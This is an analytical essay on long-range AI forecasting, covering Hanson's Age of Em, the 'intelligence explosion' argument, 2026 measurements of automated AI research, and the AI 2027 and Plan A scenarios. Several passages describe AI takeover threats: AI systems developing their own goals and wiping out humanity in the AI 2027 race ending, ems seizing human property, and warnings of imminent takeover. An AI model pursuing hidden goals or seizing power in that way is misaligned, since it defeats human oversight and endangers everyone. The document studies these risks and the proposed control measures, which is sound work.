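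This matters less for some parts of the book than for others, because its conclusions branch out from a few assumptions. The predicted fall in wages follows from those assumptions in a few steps, while Hanson's prediction that ems will be more religious than people today takes many more. He could be wrong about religion without affecting the argument about wages, but every conclusion about human-like workers depends on ems being possible.

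Henry Farrell, in a review for Washington Monthly, doubted that social science could support such specific predictions, though he thought it could identify the forces that limit what may happen. He also thought Hanson was wrong to expect competition to lead quickly to efficient institutions. Farrell valued the book as he would good science fiction, for widening his sense of what was possible. He thought a future of exploitation and hierarchy, as in Hannu Rajaniemi's novels about copied minds, was at least as plausible as one of markets.

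In Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he was predicting the social climate, not the weather. Nobody can forecast rain a year ahead, but we can predict that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet. He saw his scenario as the middle of a wide range of possibilities. He is right that knowing which forces limit the future helps people judge which outcomes are likely. But climate scientists can test their models against a long record of measurements, whereas Hanson's historical argument for monthly doubling relies on two jumps in growth, one of them in prehistory.

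Caplan's main economic objection was to monthly doubling. He expected planning rules, scarce resources and tasks that ems do badly to slow growth. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that obstacles delay a new era without preventing it. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that faster growth means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and called even a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous. Caplan has no good evidence for odds that low, but his doubts about the speed are well founded, since Hanson's own formal model gives a doubling time of 18 months.

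Other critics asked whether social science based on humans would apply to ems. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson supported the claim that ems would gather in cities by citing a news article about Amazon's large data centres. In Overcoming Bias' *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson argued more convincingly that most of the forces that create cities would remain, while traffic congestion would largely disappear.

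Baum also doubted that humans would keep their wealth among much smarter ems. Hanson replied that clever people today don't take everything from everyone else, and that retired people keep their savings although they have less power than workers. But workers have a personal reason to protect retirees' savings, because they expect to retire themselves. Ems would not have that reason, because they would not expect to become human.

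Caplan showed that the speed of ems makes even a small risk to humans add up quickly. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the combined chance over a hundred generations would be about 40 percent, and ems could go through that many in a few human years or less. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the em era. That leaves the promise of a comfortable human retirement very weak.

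In *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) argues that Hanson is too optimistic about ems themselves. He notes that the book's longest discussion of war is about two and a half pages. Clans that care about loyalty, status and property have plenty to fight over, and war could produce powerful states instead of lightly regulated markets. Musgrave still wants more social scientists to attempt this kind of work.

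### Putting people in a simulated future

Experiments can check some of the steps. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose giving people a simulated version of a future technology, changing one feature at a time, and measuring what they do. They aim to learn about a technology's effects while people can still change its design or regulate it.

In their own work on driverless cars, for example, they asked people whom a car should save if it could not avoid a crash. People generally approved of cars that save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy cars that protect their passengers. If a government required the kind of car people approve of, it might therefore put them off buying one. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world, and these differed between cultures.

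Other researchers have built more realistic simulations. In one experiment, participants worked for a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck by itself, while hidden experimenters watched on cameras and controlled its decisions. Participants tended to obey it. This is better evidence about obedience than a survey, because participants had to respond to an order instead of guessing how they would react.

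Rahwan and colleagues list three ways in which such experiments can mislead:

- People today may not react as future users will.
- The real technology may turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, which is not how the field developed.
- Society may change in the meantime, as when the Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

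For these reasons they recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. An hour-long experiment can't show how a society changes over a generation. A treatment that let people live for centuries would alter so much else that participants could not realistically imagine their lives. For AI, they suggest studying narrower uses, such as medical triage or lie detection, instead of the most sweeping scenarios.

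Researchers who keep to the near future can still ask the wrong question. When driverless taxis spread through San Francisco in 2023, firefighters complained that the cars blocked fire engines, a problem that the crash dilemmas did not cover.

Experiments of this kind could test a key step in Hanson's model, though not whether an economy could double every month. Researchers could offer customers the same service from a person or a machine, at different prices, and see how many would pay extra for the person. They would have to repeat the test as the machines improved and people got used to them.

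## "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion": the argument for planning now

Hanson described one possible future in detail and mostly left readers to decide what to do about it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both researchers at Forethought, wanted governments and companies to start preparing. They argued that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century and might well begin within ten years. They tried to support all four premises of the planning position, including lead time and usefulness, which Chalmers had left open.

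### A century squeezed into ten years

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks readers to imagine that every discovery, invention and political movement of the hundred years after 1925 had arrived by 1935. In this compressed history, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb early the next year. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

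If everything ran ten times faster, including people's thoughts, history would turn out the same. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutions do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. As a real example of a fixed schedule, they note that in 2020 the American drug regulator held its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

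In the 1925 story, people's ability to make good decisions in time fails first, just as the kitchen would fail first in the head teacher's imagined school with 800 extra children.

But the story doesn't account for other things that are hard to speed up. In it, the Manhattan Project takes three months from launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. The real project spent most of its money on enormous plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, which nobody could have built in a few weeks, however fast the physicists thought. So the story helps readers see how people might cope with a tenfold speed-up, but it gives them no reason to think one is possible.

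### From "imagine" to "expect"

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask readers to imagine the next hundred years of progress happening in ten. They add that this is not just a thought experiment, because advanced AI is likely to make it happen. Forethought's newsletter version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* immediately follows the imagined decade with the sentence "This is in fact what we should expect to see."

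The newsletter is vulnerable to Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" arguments. The full paper mostly isn't, because it spends some twenty pages on evidence for the "if". That evidence has to establish the probability of the "if" by itself. The vivid story about 1925 may make the forecast more believable to readers, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

The paper also shows that a thought experiment can justify some plans. A government could conclude from the 1925 story alone that it should learn to make good decisions faster, which would also help in a pandemic. It would need stronger grounds to restrict AI research, because that would be expensive if no explosion was coming.

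Planners can learn only so much from even a good thought experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that many of the century's main challenges were "not even close to foreseeable" in 1925. Someone who had prepared for the accelerated decade might have stockpiled gas masks and never thought of nuclear weapons. They conclude that planners should favour measures that improve decisions in general, and specific measures that look good in many possible futures.

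### How the growth figures work

The forecast rests on a comparison between AI and human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to contribute as much. Their estimate of how fast it grows goes like this:

1. Developers use about 4.5 times more computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms make that power go about three times further. Together these amount to more than a tenfold increase a year.
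2. Better training also makes a model of any given ability cheaper to run, again by about ten times a year. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell 500-fold in under three years.
3. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year.
4. If AI systems can do researchers' work, the number of them that companies can run therefore grows about 25-fold a year.

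The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows 25-fold, or 2,400 percent. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" therefore says that AI effort is growing 600 times faster. This compares growth rates, so AI effort could still be tiny after a 25-fold increase. But if it started at the equivalent of 100,000 human researchers, it would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

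To work out how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take, the paper uses a standard equation from growth economics:

g = αS^λA^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" sets λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40 percent a year, a total increase of roughly 620-fold.

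MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their conservative case, they assume that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their model, this growth produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The margin is enormous, but as with von Foerster's and Roodman's curves, it depends on the equation having the right form. A footnote uses a different equation, for a world where many experiments have to be done in sequence and extra researchers soon have little to do. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concedes that the case "no longer seems clear" on this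 equation, but a concession this large should be in the main text.

The forecast does not depend on recursive self-improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a roughly even chance that AI systems doing AI research would make software progress accelerate, but even without this, they expect a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers. An argument that self-improvement will stall therefore weakens their forecast but does not refute it.

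They also expect robots to speed up industry. A robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock might replace about five employees paid $50,000 each, so it could pay for itself in under six months. Factories run by such robots could build more robots and factories, much as Hanson's ems would. This would start gradually because people would have to build the first ones.

### Which problems can wait

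"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" defines a "grand challenge" as a development whose handling could change the value of the whole future by at least one part in a thousand. The dangers include an AI takeover, new weapons, a small group seizing power, and regimes that use loyal AI systems to stay in power indefinitely. Other challenges concern the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious, claims to resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, and AI's effect on how people reason. The list also includes the chance of great shared wealth and challenges nobody has thought of yet.

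Some people who expect superintelligence think that only one problem needs work now, which is alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If alignment fails, they argue, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for instance, there is less to gain from paying people to search for drugs by hand. They give three reasons why other problems can't wait:

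- *The problem may come before the help.* A politician or company could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then also control the superintelligent AI that might have prevented it.
- *The opportunity may close early.* The 1967 treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, and the authors expected countries to make major new agreements by around 2027.
- *Early work can change the help itself.* It can affect when superintelligent advice becomes available, who gets it, and whether it flatters politicians or questions them.

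The most interesting example of a closing opportunity in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence. While neither knows who will build it first, each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. But a government that is confident of winning has less reason to sign, and both have to believe that the winner would keep its word. The paper acknowledges that making such promises credible is very difficult.

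MacAskill and Moorhouse include atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that could be highly destructive, citing Drexler's work. But when they apply the test to nanotechnology, they see limited value in preparing now, because it will probably arrive late, when much better AI can help. Nordmann reached a similar conclusion because he saw no good evidence that nanotechnology was coming at all.

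The paper recommends letting civil servants use the best AI models now, building tools that check claims and make forecasts, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. It says developers should decide in advance how their systems will behave in rare but serious cases, such as a president giving an order that may break the constitution. It suggests agreeing on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. It also recommends that AI researchers, while companies still need them, refuse to work for those that cross certain lines.

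### The evidence from 2026

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, AI could match experts on machine learning tasks that took up to about four hours. By September 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of the research at leading companies. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the brief with many others, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

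Anthropic's figure measures the share of research work that AI does, not the resulting speedup. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed-up by studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

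These are the best published figures, but they have serious limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent guess.

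METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. One doubling of the pace is very little to extrapolate from. After a year, a one-off gain from better tools would look much like the start of an explosion, but only an explosion would keep doubling the pace.

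By contrast, an October report from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times at the end of November that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent gains.

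Both statements could be true, even though they sound contradictory. The October report described the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu described its causes. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace. The situation may also have changed in between, since Google released better models that autumn. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence of an explosion than METR's estimate, because he gave no measured speed-up and used "self-improvement" broadly to cover any AI contribution to later models.

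### Naam and the missing explosion

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who is generally optimistic about technology, agreed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI was helping to improve itself, but calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going, let alone run away. In a loop that weak, the gains fade out as they did in Chalmers's example. If each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, the later improvements together add only 25 percent to the first, and if each is a tenth as large, they add 11 percent.

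MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give an example of such a loop. In 1959 Xerox released its first successful office photocopier, which saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers designing the next one. This was technically a feedback loop, but it had almost no effect on how fast photocopiers improved.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons. AI could still automate only short stretches of research, each gain in ability produced a smaller increase in speed, and faster progress required exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubted that companies could overcome these limits by running huge numbers of AI agents together. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*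 similarly argues that companies get more repetition and waste as they use more agents and computing power on a problem.

Later evidence has undercut Naam's claim about acceleration, which he published in September, less than six weeks before METR's estimate came out. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is coming, found in November that AI progress had accelerated. But they found that each unit of progress was costing more, which supports Naam's argument about diminishing returns. AI can double the speed of research without the feedback loop being strong enough to sustain itself.

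It is still unclear whether the loop could sustain itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, another Forethought report, models whether AI researchers would improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that it usually does, but Naam's calculation and Garicano and Imas's model suggest otherwise.

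The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that current data understate what is coming. Smith quotes him as saying that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can check the results and let AI systems practise thousands of times. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that weak systems will stay weak. But checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing whether an idea improves the largest models can take a very expensive training run. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he might be the next to do so.

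### Kelly: experiments take calendar time

In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made an older objection that applies even to a perfect AI researcher. The title is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI arrives. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking hard, because that also requires experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

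Kelly was right to reject a singularity in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and has working nanotechnology within days. But he went too far in telling readers they could relax. He granted that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are talking about ten years rather than days.

Protein folding has since become a good test of his argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one. AlphaFold replaced a vast number of experiments, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and drug companies still have to test their drugs on people. AI can make far more of existing data, but this helps less in fields with little data.

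In reply to this kind of objection, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI researchers could design better experiments, run more of them at once, and replace some with simulations. They also adjust their equation so that thinking counts for 70 percent of research and physical work and equipment for 30 percent. A thousand times more thinking in the same laboratories would then be worth about 126 times more research. That figure is probably too low for mathematics and much too high for a study of ageing in mice, where researchers have to wait two or three years for the mice to grow old.

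"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" adds that the pace of technology is an average across fields, so great progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. The arithmetic works, but such uneven progress would change what the century in a decade would be like. The 1925 story is frightening because of bombs, rockets and wars. Ten years that brought a century's worth of theorems and software, but only twenty years' worth of medicine and engineering, would raise fewer of the grand challenges. They would bring AI persuasion and cyberattacks early, but not large-scale mining in space.

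Kelly's point also applies, less strongly, to AI research, because developers have to train and test each new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time quickly shrinks towards zero. If a new generation always takes at least a month, there can be no singularity in von Foerster's mathematical sense. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be too fast for a parliament to keep up with.

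### Which measures need the forecast to be true

The evidence from 2026 makes the probability premise much harder to dismiss than it was in 2007, when Nordmann complained about remote possibilities, but it doesn't establish that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. METR measured a doubling of the pace at one company, on tasks with clear answers, while MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole. Whether to act therefore depends a great deal on the particular measure being considered.

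GovAI proposes three groups of measures. Governments should find out how much AI research is automated, for example by placing auditors inside companies. They should develop ways to control an intelligence explosion, including a limit on how fast AI abilities grow, secure facilities for research, and international agreements to slow down. They should also prepare society for emergencies. The table sorts these measures and those from MacAskill and Moorhouse by how much they depend on the forecast.

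| Measure | Needs the forecast? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letting civil servants use AI and training them | No | Useful with today's models |
| Auditors in AI companies and reports on automated research | No | They help show whether the forecast is true |
| Emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and job losses | No | All of these can happen without an explosion |
| Rules for how AI responds to unlawful orders | No | They matter as soon as governments rely on AI |
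| Protections for conscious AI systems | Partly | The need depends on consciousness, the urgency on speed |
| International approval for missions beyond the Solar System | Mostly | Cheap, but of little use soon without rapid industrial growth |
| A speed limit or pause on AI progress | Mostly | Costly unless the danger is fairly likely |
| Starting the explosion earlier to make it gentler | Yes | Harmful if the details are wrong |

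MacAskill and Moorhouse's last and oddest suggestion is that speeding up progress in AI algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, spreading the change over more years. This could work if an explosion is coming anyway and its size depends on how much improvement is left. If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, it would bring dangerous abilities sooner without any benefit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting early because little is lost if much of the preparation turns out to be unnecessary. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison suits the measures in the first four rows of the table, which require little sacrifice and bring benefits even without an intelligence explosion. It is less convincing for a long pause, which could delay new medicines as well as new weapons. Preparing the means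 to verify a pause requires much less sacrifice than pausing, so a government can do that on weaker evidence.

Smith now doubts that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman at most things soon, whether or not it improves itself in a runaway loop. If he is right, several measures in the table are urgent even if Naam is correct about the loop. The case for a speed limit would then rest on what AI systems can do at a given time, rather than on a prediction that they are about to improve much faster.

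Agreeing on a sign that the explosion has begun would reduce the need for a forecast, but only if people can recognise the sign. Anthropic already had an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not say for certain whether they had, even after seeing extensive internal data.

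## From AI 2027 to AI 2040: a forecast turned into a plan

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted a very fast decade but did not say what would happen in any particular month. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, highly ranked forecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues predicted events in specific months. In July 2026 their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, about what governments should do instead.

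AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of them, Agent-2. In March its successor, Agent-3, becomes a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By the end of the year AI outperforms people at everything. When the people in charge find signs that the newest system has goals of its own, the story splits into two endings. In one, they keep racing to stay ahead of China, and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down and keep control of AI, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

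### How they built the story

The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. They finished the race ending first, then added a second because they also wanted a more hopeful one. But they insist in the scenario that they were aiming for accuracy and were not recommending either ending.

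Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it livelier, argues in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that five research supplements turn it from a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. The supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security.

The timelines supplement starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Early in 2025, the best systems could do 15-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. Getting from there to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires 13 doublings, which at four months each would take until the middle of 2029. AI 2027 assumes that the trend keeps speeding up. If each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one before,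 for example, the 13 doublings take about 23 months and end in early 2027. The full model also adds time for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering.

The takeoff supplement describes what happens next using a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up AI progress overall by about 25 percent. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but its multiplier is only 4, because programming is just one part of research and experiments still take time. The forecast therefore allows for the delays that Kelly had in mind. It also allows for diminishing returns. If human researchers would reach the limits of a technique after five to ten years, AI with a multiplier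 of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

The title made the forecast look more definite than it was. For the authors, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, but even a year with a 15 percent chance is the mode if every other year has less. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, was later. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030. The authors also thought that the progress they describe during 2027 could go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving one detail of the plot perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, since nobody can predict an AI's exact goal.

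### A curve that reaches infinity again

A physicist who blogs as titotal made the main technical criticism in June 2025. If every doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed share, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, as in von Foerster's population equation. In the example above, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than 27 months, whatever its starting value. If the best AI of early 2025 could only do tasks that take a person one second, it would have needed almost 23 doublings instead of 13 to reach tasks that take a working year. The extra doublings would have delayed that date by less than three months. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed speeding up, and the measurements hardly matter.

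The criticism is right about the curve, though the full model mixed accelerating trends with steadier ones. The trend could also speed up because someone who can work alone for a month probably has most of the skills needed to work alone for a year, so later doublings may be easier. Six years of data isn't enough to show how much easier. Some defenders replied that the forecast came from the authors' wider judgement about AI research, not from the curves. If so, refuting the curves doesn't refute the forecast, but Alexander's supplements also support it less than readers would assume.

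In July 2025 the authors announced changes that moved their median back by a year and a half. In December they corrected the time-horizon graph on the website because they had generated the original curve incorrectly.

Their dates then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

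The speed-up they inferred from METR's report was five months ahead of the original story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. The group published this failure itself, with tentative explanations. Still, forecasts that move by years in both directions within 20 months are a poor basis for any plan that depends on getting the year right.

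Other forecasters revised their dates at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Many of them were reacting to the same METR report about one company, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

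### How the dated claims fared

The story makes enough dated claims for people to check it. The group graded the 2025 claims in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and looked at 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The revenue comparison for September 2026 comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026).

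| Claim in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |
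| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | The group saw no sign of it |
| Best Chinese models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | They were about 7 months behind |
| Leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

The group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that rate, an event the story places 12 months after publication would happen after about 18 months, and the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

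The figure depends heavily on the method. The group averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, with a median of 84. The time horizon grew slightly faster than in a central run of the model, but at only two-thirds of the pace shown on the mistaken graph. The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the total, while AI's contribution to research, on which the whole story depends, was at 17 percent of the prediction. An AI 2027 co-author replied that company revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

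By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including a clear miss on mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The group also made its new forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the authors had already been assuming this, though their supplements implied otherwise. The condition makes sense for people campaigning for a slowdown, but it turns the forecasts into projections. If governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

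### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation in the form of a story. Its authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do offer the effects that follow in the story as predictions. Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this story. Instead, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan has four principles:

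1. *Buy time:* Both countries ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at roughly its historical pace.
2. *Publish the research:* Data centres that train the most advanced systems make their methods public. Those that serve customers can stay private.
3. *Spread the technology:* Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a lead big enough to dominate the others.
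4. *Make progress reversible:* If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing hardware that the other has added since signing it, for example with kill switches.

The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design them. They would also locate all existing chips and put new and old ones in data centres that both sides can audit.

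The authors call the fourth principle "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear standoff. Suppose each country has 10 million advanced chips when it signs and 60 million a few years later. If one government breaks the deal to race ahead, both countries lose the 50 million chips they added and return to 10 million, so the government gains little by cheating.

Nobody can destroy what researchers have learned, though. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse used, they would make up for a sixfold cut in chips, from 60 million to 10 million, in about 20 months. Plan A is meant to slow such improvement, but a deal that failed after several years would still leave both countries with much better methods than they had in 2029. They would also know each other's methods, because both had been publishing them.

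### Why write a plan as a story?

The authors' main reason is what they call scenario scrutiny, which means testing a proposal by trying to write a detailed, believable story in which it works. They think most proposals for AI policy fail this test. The writer has to say who signs, who inspects and what happens when an inspector finds something, and often discovers a side effect that the proposal left out. The authors compare this to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody can predict how a war would go.

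In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the plan, complains that rival plans are too abstract because their writers try to stay consistent with many possible futures, which makes the plans' drawbacks hard to see. He wants others to write competing scenarios, including for plans that might be better than his. Planners at the research organisation RAND prefer to start from many futures, which guards against choosing a plan that works only in the future its authors imagined.

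Scenario scrutiny is a good way to find faults in a plan, but it is much weaker evidence that the plan will succeed, because the writers also decide how everyone responds. In *AI 2040*, for example, the deal arrives just in time. A believable story shows that the plan could avert some of the loss, but not how much. Exercises in which opponents choose their own moves are a harder test. The group used some for both scenarios, and sceptical officials could run more.

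### What Plan A depends on

The authors state the first two of these assumptions openly. The others follow from how the plan is supposed to work.

1. *Superintelligence is close.* The authors think companies will probably build it within one to ten years.
2. *A race would end very badly.* They believe that no company has an adequate way to control superintelligence, or will have enough of a lead to slow down alone. Even a controllable superintelligence would give a handful of people power over everyone else.
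3. *Both governments prefer a tie.* The United States and China have to sign, and then keep to the deal under later leaders.
4. *Inspectors can catch cheats.* Hidden chips and secret projects must stay too small to matter.
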